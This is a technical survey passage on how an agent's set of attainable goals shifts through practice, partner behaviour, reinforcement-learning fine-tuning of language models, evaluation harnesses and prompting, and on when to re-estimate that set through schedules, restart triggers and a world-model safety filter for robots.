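Kumar and colleagues' robot predicts how much one more attempt at each skill would improve that skill, and practises the one whose improvement would help most with the jobs people give it. Unlike absolute learning progress, which allows for forgetting, these predictions assume that a skill never gets worse with learning. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, but they want the robot to be optimistic so that it doesn't deliberately avoid practising a skill.

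Assuming that practice never makes a skill worse is reasonable when choosing what to practise, because a wasted attempt does little harm. The assumption is much stronger when applied to the set of goals the agent can reach, since it implies that training never removes a goal from that set. Feasible policy iteration gives a similar guarantee for avoiding failure, but only when it stores its values in exact tables. Kumar and colleagues' robot uses small neural networks in which related skills share weights, so practice at placing a ball can also change how the robot places a ring.

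It is unclear from the published results whether the robot's skills ever got worse. In one of five real-world runs of the toy-clearing task, the robot completed all three test tasks after 120 practice steps but only two of three after 240. With so few tests, the drop could easily be due to chance.

A hidden loss can also lead the robot's planner to choose a worse plan. The planner multiplies the estimated competences of the skills in each plan and chooses the plan with the highest result. Suppose plan A uses two skills with estimated competences of 0.9, giving 0.81, while plan B has a success rate of 0.75. If one of plan A's skills has fallen to 0.5, plan A now succeeds only 45 per cent of the time, but the robot still chooses it. The robot should eventually correct this error, because it keeps using the skill and recording its failures.

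### Competence that depends on a partner

An agent's competence can also change because another agent has changed. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two agents in a room with several doors. Each door needs two keys, and each agent can carry only one, so they have to work on the same door. But each agent chooses its own goal and can't see the other's.

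Suppose there are ten doors, and two agents open a door 95 per cent of the time when both are working on it. If they choose doors independently and at random, they choose the same one only 10 per cent of the time. Each agent will then record a success rate of about 9.5 per cent for any given door. If they learn to coordinate and choose the same door 90 per cent of the time, the rate rises to about 86 per cent, although neither has become better at opening doors. At a threshold of 0.5, all ten doors enter the reachable set. The doors leave the set if the partner starts choosing differently.

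Nisioti and colleagues found that agents that chose goals independently failed to master the full range of goals, while agents that pursued the same cooperative goal succeeded. In another setup, the agents learned to coordinate by sending messages. Before each episode, one agent picked a goal and sent a message, which the other used to choose its own goal. This worked as well as having a central controller align the goals.

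Nisioti and colleagues gave both agents the same goal in the final evaluation. In the example, the agents would score 95 per cent on such a test even if they succeeded only 9.5 per cent of the time when left to themselves. Both figures are correct for their own conditions, so an estimate of competence on a shared goal has to specify what the partner is doing.

The formal definition of the reachable set includes the partner's behaviour in the transition probabilities $T$, so when the partner learns, the agent's environment changes, even if the building and the agent's own parameters stay the same. A stored checkpoint therefore can't guarantee that the agent will still attain a shared goal, unless someone has also stored the partner's policy and can run the two together.

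## What do fine-tuning, larger budgets and new tools do to what a language model agent can attain?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent built on one may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An estimate of its reachable set therefore has to specify how many attempts the agent gets. If it solves task $g$ with probability $p_g$ per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the set for $k$ attempts at threshold $c$ is

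$$R_k(c)=\{\,g:\ 1-(1-p_g)^k\ge c\,\}.$$

An agent that solves a task 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, because $1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$. The task is therefore in the set of tasks the agent can attain if the threshold is 80 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent, which would require a success rate of about 2.3 per cent per attempt.

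Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded and the failures do no damage. Both conditions usually hold when an agent writes a program that has to pass a set of tests. But if an agent sends a customer 100 different emails and only one is correct, the customer also receives the 99 wrong ones and may not be able to tell which to trust.

The set of attainable tasks also needs a limit on attempts. *Taming AI Bots* (2023), a theoretical study of whether users can steer language models, notes that a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with non-zero probability. With unlimited attempts, the set would contain every task that has a written answer.

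Researchers usually report pass@k, which is the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Even at large $k$, the list of problems a model solves is a noisy measure of what it can do. A model that solves a problem on 0.5 per cent of attempts has a 28 per cent chance of failing all of 256 attempts. If someone tested the same model twice, that problem would appear on only one of the two lists 40 per cent of the time.

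### Does reinforcement learning enlarge the set?

Many developers improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training enables the model to solve new problems or only raises its success rate on problems it could already solve.

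Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before RLVR (base models) with the same models after it on mathematical, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

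Lucky guesses could inflate such results, since a wrong mathematical argument can still end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved on another benchmark, GSM8K. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Yue and colleagues conclude that everything the trained models do was already available in the base models. Part of the evidence for this broader claim is weak, because their test of how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions used only two problems.

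The 2025 paper *ProRL* argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can attain if it goes on for long enough. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that ProRL's gains came on unfamiliar reasoning tasks, where the base model did badly.

Gains and losses can also occur in the same training run. Suqin Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable early in training, but the trained model no longer solved a larger number of problems that the base model could solve. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, can therefore fall even when some new problems become solvable.

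Yuan and colleagues then trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times in a row. On the harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. The model had no correct answers to learn from, but training made its wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for answers it hadn't tried.

Agents that use tools may have more to gain. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and questions that need two searches in sequence. For example, the agent must identify a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of interaction in each, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81.

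The trained agent had gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would occur about one time in nine, so this result alone is weak evidence. On another 100 questions, which needed two unrelated searches, the trained agent again gained five and lost one. A split at least as favourable as the combined ten gains and two losses would occur by chance about one time in 50. On 100 mathematics problems without the search tool, the agent gained three and lost three.

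It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that models whose earlier training included two-part problems later solved problems with three to five parts, while models that had learned only the individual skills didn't improve. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), however, found that learning the skills separately was enough. After reinforcement learning on combined problems, a one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 37 per cent in the paper's zero-shot test. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the difference.

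A list of the problems a model could solve before RLVR can therefore be wrong afterwards. It may include problems the model can no longer solve, so it isn't a reliable inner estimate. If Yuan and Zhai are right about the gains, it also omits problems the model has learned to solve, so it isn't an outer estimate either. Yue, Yuan and Zhai all used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the balance between gains and losses may be different in larger models.

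### Why a model can gain on one attempt and lose on many

Suppose a model has two methods for a set of ten problems. Method A always solves eight of them and never the other two, and method B does the reverse. The base model picks A 60 per cent of the time. Because A succeeds more often, training reinforces it more, until the model picks it 98 per cent of the time.

| Attempts | Average success before training | Average success after training |
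|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 79% |
| 2 | 80% | 81% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% |

The trained model does much better on its first attempt, but the base model overtakes it by the third. The trained model now solves the two problems that need method B in 2 per cent of attempts, so it usually fails to solve them within ten attempts but usually solves them within 100. Whether they are still in the reachable set therefore depends on how many attempts the budget allows.

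Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a general version of this. In his model, training multiplies the probability of each method by a factor that grows with the method's average success, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose each method can solve some problems that no other method can. Then any gain in average success on one attempt lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If, in addition, the problems the base model found hardest depend entirely on methods with below-average success, the base model is certain to overtake the trained model at large $k$.

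Nothing is lost if one method is at least as good as every other on every problem, because the model can then move all its probability to that method. A loss also requires the model to use the same probabilities for every problem. With a separate policy for each problem, it could improve on one without getting worse at another.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, but he assumes that the list of methods is fixed, that no method improves, and that the base model uses every method with nonzero probability. These assumptions rule out most of the ways training could widen that range. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that learns a new method during training or learns to carry out an old one more accurately.

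Reinforcement learning could make a rare correct answer more common, but *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains why the answer may disappear instead. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. All eight answers then get the same score, and the model learns little or nothing from them. Training on other problems changes the same parameters and may make the correct answer rarer before the model has sampled it often enough for training to reinforce it. This is the interference described earlier for delivery robots.

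Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH. The table shows pass@k on test problems, with the trained models' results averaged over three training runs.

| Attempts | Base model | After GRPO | After GRPO with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

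GRPO more than doubled the success rate on one attempt, but its advantage was gone by 256 attempts. The remaining difference of 0.8 points is about as large as the typical variation between training runs, so the number of solvable problems hardly changed. A larger budget of attempts mattered more than training, since the base model almost matched the trained model's single-attempt success rate with four attempts and was well ahead of it with 16.

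A model can start solving many problems and stop solving many others while its total stays stable. Zhou reports that, on a separate set of 3,000 problems, GRPO lost an average of 654 that the base model had solved only rarely. The same paper puts the losses among problems of every kind at 201, which is hard to reconcile with 654. The table is better evidence than either count.

The last column shows Zhou's remedy. Before training on a problem, the algorithm samples eight answers from the base model. If at least one is correct, it trains as usual; otherwise, it keeps the model close to the base model on that problem. This improved the results at every budget, so better first attempts don't seem to require losing rare answers.

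The losses can also continue after the gains have nearly stopped. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Anyone who tracked only the accuracy of single attempts would have missed this decline.

### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

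In 2024, Wołczyk and colleagues described forgetting in fine-tuned reinforcement learning agents, and more recent studies have found it in language models. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems of different difficulty and compared pass@128 on three benchmarks to test how difficulty affects forgetting.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
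| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on easy problems lowered results the most on two of the benchmarks, although the model's training scores improved most on those problems. Training on hard problems slightly raised two of the three results, but the gains were small enough to be noise.

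The benefit of training on hard problems didn't last. When Nguyen and colleagues extended this training from 512 to 2,048 steps, pass@128 fell. The model kept improving on problems that the base model had always failed, but its performance on easier ones fell by more.

Nguyen and colleagues use this result to explain the disagreement over *ProRL*. On an unfamiliar task, the base model can do little, so it has little to forget, and most of the changes are gains. On school and competition mathematics, where the base model already solves most problems given enough attempts, forgetting can hide the gains. This seems to be the best available explanation, but they ran their own long experiment only on mathematics.

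They also reproduced the pattern with a small network that classifies images, which let them control everything the network had seen. They first trained it on data in which some classes were much more common than others. Reinforcement learning on the rare classes then improved pass@k until the network began to forget the common ones. Pass@k didn't decline when they started from a network with random parameters, which had nothing to forget.

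A model can forget without changing much internally. Nguyen and colleagues predicted the outputs of four models trained by reinforcement learning, using only the base model and a first-order correction for the change in its parameters. The errors, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero when two probability distributions are identical), were between 0.04 and 0.13, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained to imitate example answers. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that RLVR alters a model's final output distribution without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. As with policy churn, the size of the change in the network doesn't reliably indicate how much the set of what the agent can attain has changed.

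Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, can add or remove abilities. Zhai and colleagues trained a second agent on worked examples of the same 200 problems they had used for reinforcement learning. On the questions that need two searches in sequence, this agent failed seven that the base model could solve and solved three that the base model could not, so its total fell from 77 to 73. Its total on mathematics, which was not part of the training, rose from 84 to 89.

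Yue and colleagues, by contrast, found a large improvement at every $k$ in a model trained on long written reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The difference may come from the training examples. Zhai and colleagues built theirs from a dataset's notes on which paragraphs contain the answer. Those notes show an agent what to look up, but perhaps not how to reason about what it finds.

Whoever runs the agent can avoid these losses by keeping the base model and dividing the attempts between it and the trained model, as with the stored checkpoints described earlier. In the example with methods A and B, ten attempts by the trained model solve an average of 84 per cent of the problems, while five attempts by each model solve 99 per cent. If the trained model goes first, the success rate on the first attempt is still 79 per cent. But a user can't do this when a company hosts the model and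 retires old versions.

### The same model in two harnesses

What an agent can attain can also change while its weights stay the same. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another.

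The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
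|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made a bigger difference than the reasoning effort. The model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about \$18,800, while the one that scored 62.7 per cent cost about \$26,100, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the difference.

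ARC-AGI-3 also measures how few actions a player needs, so these two scores don't give the sizes of the reachable sets. A score of 62.7 per cent, for example, doesn't mean that the model failed 37.3 per cent of the games. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which the reachable set grew. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level of this game beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compact its conversations. OpenAI was testing its own product, and this is a single game, but five extra levels are hard to explain by the scoring.

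Comparing results from different harnesses can overstate a new model's improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which the technology news site had itself published, between 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The new model accounts for the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, and the change of harness accounts for the remaining 37 points.

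A harness that lets a model run code also makes it harder to list the agent's tools in advance, because the agent can write new ones during the run. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added the rules of combat, and then wrote a second program to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

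### More attempts or longer ones

An agent's budget can grow through more attempts or through more rounds of interaction in each attempt, and one can't always replace the other. Zhai and colleagues varied both while keeping the model's weights fixed. They write pass@$(k,T)$ for the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts of up to $T$ rounds each.

On questions that needed two unrelated searches, results stopped improving after two rounds. When the second search depends on the first, an agent that can search only once per attempt cannot look up both facts, however many attempts it gets, so it has to guess or rely on what it remembers from training. An estimate that gives the number of attempts but not the length of each one therefore leaves out part of the budget.

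Zhai and colleagues also argue that extra rounds cannot lower the probability of success, because the agent doesn't have to use them. This holds if the agent behaves the same way under both limits and stops when it has an answer. A larger budget cannot shrink the best-case set, but a real agent may behave differently with a larger budget and can apparently do worse. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning effort and 17.5 per cent with low effort.

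### What a prompt can make a model produce

Prompts change what a model does without changing its weights, and some researchers have borrowed the reachable set from control theory to study them. The prompt is the control, and the model's output is the state to be reached. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) assumes that the model always picks the most likely next token, a token being a word or part of one, so the same prompt always gives the same output. If $x_0$ is a fixed piece of text, such as a developer's instructions, the reachable output set for prompts of up to $m$ tokens is

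$$R^m(x_0)=\{\,y:\ \text{some prompt of at most } m \text{ tokens makes the model output } y\,\}.$$

This set lies between the two kinds distinguished at the start. It holds the model fixed, as the agent's reachable set does, but allows the best possible prompt, as the best-case set allows the best possible policy. A user who hasn't found the right prompt will get less out of the model than the set contains.

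Nobody can compute the set by trying every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts. *What's the Magic Word?* therefore proves limits on what self-attention, a central component of these models, can output. These limits give an outer estimate for that component.

*Taming AI Bots* calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model almost certain to express that meaning within a limited number of steps, so a single lucky output is not enough. The limit might be a working day for the person who writes the prompts. A shorter day or a shorter prompt reduces the set of meanings that person can get the model to express, just as fewer attempts reduce the set in the definition of $R_k(c)$.

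*GenCtrl* (2026) estimates the reachable sets of language models and image generators from samples. Its bounds are "probably approximately correct", meaning that the estimate is within a stated error with a stated probability. It also estimates which outputs are reachable from every starting state, and finds that current models are rarely controllable in this sense, even on simple tasks.

A guarantee of this kind applies only to the system that produced the samples, so it doesn't carry over to a fine-tuned version of the model. But if somebody kept a working prompt for each output on the old list, they could run those prompts on the new version. Any prompt that still works confirms that its output is reachable. A failure is much weaker evidence that the output is unreachable, because a different prompt might produce it.

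## Should the set be re-estimated on a schedule or on a signal?

Testing a delivery robot every week costs money even when nothing has changed, but testing it once a year may leave its owner relying on a wrong estimate for months. If the reachable set drifts steadily, a short calculation gives the cheapest interval between tests. If it changes in sudden jumps, waiting for a sign of change before testing can be much cheaper, but it misses changes that give no sign.

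### The cheapest period under steady drift

Suppose each estimate costs $c$, staleness then grows from zero at a steady rate of $v$ units per day, and each unit of staleness costs $k$ per day. If the owner re-estimates every $P$ days, staleness reaches $vP$ just before the next estimate and averages $vP/2$. The total cost per day is

$$C(P)=\frac{c}{P}+\frac{kvP}{2}.$$

A longer period lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, $-c/P^2+kv/2$, to zero gives the cheapest period:

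$$P^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{kv}}.$$

At this period, the owner's daily spending on new estimates equals the daily harm from old ones, and the total is $\sqrt{2ckv}$ per day. Inventory managers use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at a time.

Say a round of tests costs 100 euros, the robot's set moves by 0.1 parcels a day, and each parcel of error in the outdated estimate costs 5 euros a day. The owner should test every 20 days, at a total cost of 10 euros a day. If the set starts to move four times as fast, the best interval between tests halves to 10 days and the daily cost doubles to 20 euros.

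The owner doesn't need to know the drift rate $v$ precisely, which helps because $v$ is usually a guess. An owner who misses the fourfold increase and keeps testing every 20 days pays 25 euros a day, compared with 20 for one who adjusts the period. The earlier bound on how far a change in the environment can move the feasibility set gives only an upper limit on $v$, so a period based on it may be shorter than necessary.

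Estimation error adds a roughly constant daily loss, which doesn't affect the best period. Running more trials per estimate reduces that error but lengthens the best period, because it raises $c$. Doubling $c$ makes the best period about 40 per cent longer.

A constant $k$ suits the earlier example with two actions, where the agent's miss grew in proportion to staleness, but not a safety margin. Suppose a robot keeps 3 metres from a wall and needs 2 metres to stop, but brake wear adds 0.1 metres to its stopping distance every day. The wear does no harm for 10 days, and then the robot can hit the wall. The owner has to re-estimate within 10 days, however much effort that takes, or within 2.5 days if the brakes wear four times as fast.

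### Restarts in reinforcement learning

Non-stationary reinforcement learning, in which the environment changes while the agent learns, has a similar timing problem. Many of its algorithms restart, which means they discard what the agent has learned. The usual measure of performance is dynamic regret, the total gap between the reward the agent receives and the reward the best policy for each moment would have received. The usual measure of change is the variation budget $\Delta$, which adds up the largest changes in rewards and transition probabilities from each episode to the next.

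Under steady drift, losses keep accumulating whichever method is used. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) proves that if the variation budget grows in proportion to time, so does the regret. The period formula likewise gives a loss of $\sqrt{2ckv}$ per day that never falls, however long the agent runs.

RestartQ-UCB, the algorithm that Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, restarts on a schedule. Each restart sets every action's estimated value to the highest it could possibly be, which makes the agent try everything again. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ steps in total, the number of periods between restarts is

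$$D=S^{-1/3}A^{-1/3}\Delta^{2/3}H^{-2/3}T^{1/3}.$$

Four times as much variation in the same time therefore calls for about 2.5 times as many periods, whereas the formula above would only double them. The results differ because the regret from relearning isn't fixed, but typically grows with the square root of the time since a restart. The loss per day then has the form $a/\sqrt{P}+bvP$, so the best $P$ is proportional to $v^{-2/3}$. Mao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have a much better worst-case regret.

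In practice this schedule wastes a lot of learning. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that RestartQ-UCB often restarted while the agent was already earning as much as it could. Their alternative watches the agent's rewards. It measures how many episodes the agent first took to learn, and uses that number as a window. Let $r_L$ be the total reward in the first window, $r_B$ the best total in any window so far, $r_C$ the total in the latest window, and $n$ the number of windows left. The agent restarts if

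$$n\,r_C<r_L+(n-1)\,r_B.$$

The left side is the total reward the agent would get by carrying on. The right side is what it would get by restarting, assuming it spends one window relearning and then does as well as it ever has. If $r_L=20$, $r_B=100$ and $r_C$ has fallen to 70, restarting yields more reward than carrying on with five windows left (420 against 350), but less with two (120 against 140). A fixed schedule doesn't depend on how far reward has fallen or how much time is left to recover.

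This trigger reduced dynamic regret compared with RestartQ-UCB by 74 per cent in small random environments, and by 45 per cent in an environment that resembles a combination lock and changes abruptly every 1,001 episodes. The version Nonaka and colleagues tested also kept some of the old values at each restart, so the better timing accounts for only part of the gain. They ran each test only five times, and say that one could construct environments in which their trigger does worse than a schedule.

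A trigger can also be too insensitive to be useful. Wei and Luo's MASTER algorithm (2021) restarts when either of two statistical tests detects a change, and it needs no advance estimate of how much the environment will vary. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024), Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli prove that neither test can detect a change in a run shorter than 1.24 billion steps. In their simulations, an agent chose among five slot machines 100,000 times while the payouts changed. MASTER never detected a change, and it did about as well as an algorithm that restarted at random on 5 per cent of steps.

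Detectors designed to pick up changes quickly did much better, and generally beat even random restarts whose frequency Gerogiannis and colleagues had matched to the real rate of change. This is good evidence for re-estimating on a signal rather than on a schedule, but the agents tested were choosing among slot machines, so they had only one state and could try every option at any time.

### Event-triggered learning

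Event-triggered learning monitors the accuracy of a model instead of the agent's reward. Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control* for machines that share a network. One machine measures a moving object, and another needs to know the object's state. Both run the same model of the object's motion, and the first machine sends a message only when the prediction is off by more than a set amount. A correct model implies a certain average time between messages, and the machines learn a new model if the actual average differs too much from it.

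Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Event-triggered Learning*, give the condition for this. If $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$ are the last $n$ intervals between messages, the machines learn a new model when

$$\Bigl|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tau_i-\mathbb{E}[\tau]\Bigr|\ \ge\ \kappa,\qquad \kappa=\tau_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ is the average interval under the model, and $\tau_{\max}$ is the longest interval allowed. If the model is correct, the chance of a false alarm at any one check is at most $\alpha$.

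In one simulation, the object keeps 90 per cent of its displacement from one step to the next, but the model assumes 80 per cent. Under the model, messages should come about every 28.6 steps, but the first 300 took 4,961 steps, an average of 16.5 each. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\tau_{\max}=100$, the threshold $\kappa$ is about 7.8 steps, so the gap of 12 steps exceeded it and triggered learning. To detect a gap half as large, the machines would need to halve $\kappa$, which takes four times as many messages. An owner therefore has to trade off false alarms, delay and sensitivity to small changes.

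Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues also tested the method on a cart that balances a pole. After 240 seconds, they added weights to the top of the pole, and messages became more frequent. They had set the trigger to fire only after a mismatch had lasted 120 seconds, so that it would ignore brief disturbances. The system then learned a new model, and the real intervals between messages matched the predicted ones again. The two-minute delay was tolerable because the pole stayed upright in the meantime, but it would be far too long for a robot driving towards a wall.

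Checking only the average can also miss a bad model. Solowjow and Trimpe built a model that overestimates both the noise and how quickly the object settles down. The errors cancel out, so the average interval between messages is almost exactly what the model predicts, although a correct model would need only half as many messages. A second trigger, which compares the whole distribution of intervals, detected the mismatch.

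None of this re-estimates a reachable set, and a wrong model doesn't always mean the set has moved. But this kind of trigger can save a lot of money when changes are sudden and rare. Suppose the robot's set jumps by 10 parcels about once every 100 days instead of drifting by 0.1 parcels a day. The average rate is the same, so testing every 20 days still costs about 10 euros a day. A trigger that detects each jump after three days and gives one false alarm every 200 days would cost 3 euros a day, half for tests and half for harm done before detection.

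A trigger is much less useful when drift is steady. It would prompt a new estimate at fairly regular intervals, each time the accumulated drift became large enough to detect, so the owner could have scheduled those estimates in advance.

### Checking predictions against observations

Robots need a much faster signal. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, September 2026) describes a safety filter that checks the robot's predictions at every step. The robot has a world model, a neural network that compresses each camera view into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state. Cao and Bansal train the safety value function inside this model, so the function inherits the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a fast turn is harmless, the value function will rate the turn as safe.

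The filter leaves the value function unchanged but trusts it less when recent predictions have been wrong. At each step, it does the following:

1. It infers the current latent state $z_t$ from the cameras and measures its distance from the prediction $\hat z_t$, which gives the error $e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$.
2. It uses the errors so far to choose a radius.
3. It predicts the next latent state if the robot does what it was about to do, and searches within the radius for the state with the lowest safety value.
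4. If this worst value is too low, a separate safety policy takes control.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. The designer chooses a target $\alpha$ for the share of errors that may exceed the radius. The filter keeps a working level $\alpha_t$ and updates it after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

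Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The next radius is approximately the $(1-\alpha_{t+1})$ quantile of the errors seen so far.

With Cao and Bansal's settings of $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, an error outside the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and an error inside raises it by 0.01, so $\alpha_t$ stays steady when one error in five falls outside. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, one error outside moves the radius from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors. After five such errors in a row, $\alpha_t$ reaches zero and the rule would make the radius infinite. Cao and Bansal cap the radius because searching too far from the prediction would turn up states that make no physical sense. The radius starts at the cap and usually shrinks as the filter collects data.

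They compared this filter with three others in a simulation of a car that has to steer around obstacles. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs and then added a slippery region in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One baseline, LatentSafe, doesn't adapt. The table shows what happened to the signals the other filters use.

| Filter | What the signal compares | Signal in the slippery region |
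|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | Predictions of several models with one another | Stayed below its threshold until the collision |
| ACoFi | The safety value with its own training target | Stayed at zero for several steps |
| Cao and Bansal | The predicted state with the observed one | Rose sharply on entry |

All three baselines collided, while Cao and Bansal's filter intervened early enough to steer the car away. The models in UNISafe's ensemble had all learned from the same kind of data, so their predictions agreed but were all wrong. ACoFi's signal failed for a similar reason, because the value function and its training target both came from the incorrect world model. Only the third signal uses a new observation to check a prediction.

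The other experiments used a Franka Panda robot arm. In simulation, it had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the best alternative. Cao and Bansal then made the model worse by changing the length of its time steps or giving it old camera images. Their filter still had the most successes, but UNISafe had fewer failures, partly because it intervened so often that the arm stalled and didn't finish the task.

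The real arm's task was to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures with each of the four filters under each of three conditions, 480 runs in total. In ordinary conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented hardly any, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When the cameras' images were 10 steps old, the best baseline prevented half as many failures as the new filter. The search raised the new filter's average time per step to 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this was within the 67 milliseconds available.

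These results favour checking predictions against observations. However, the arm was replaying recorded movements, so the runs don't show how a task policy would continue after the filter intervened. In the simulation, the policy did have to continue, and it sometimes failed to finish because it had never learned to resume after an interruption.

### Limits of the coverage guarantee

Cao and Bansal prove that the prediction error will usually stay within the radius. Over $T$ steps, the share of errors outside the radius is, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\mathrm{cal}}$, no more than

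$$\alpha+\alpha_{\mathrm{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

The second term is there because of the cap. Cao and Bansal record a set of calibration runs and choose a cap large enough that, in most runs, no more than a share $\alpha_{\mathrm{traj}}$ of the errors would exceed it. The last term allows for the time the filter takes to adapt and equals $17/T$ at their settings.

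Together, these terms give only a weak guarantee over a short run. In the simulated arm task, $\alpha_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is 0.1, so up to 47 per cent of errors may fall outside the radius in a run of 100 steps. On the real arm, which takes 15 steps a second, $\alpha_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is 0.25. The limit for a ten-second run is then 56 per cent, and it holds with a probability of only 75 per cent. The arm may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

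The guarantee also doesn't control when the misses happen. If a car's predictions are good for 90 steps and bad for the last 10 before a crash, only 10 per cent of the errors fall outside the radius, which is well within the limit.

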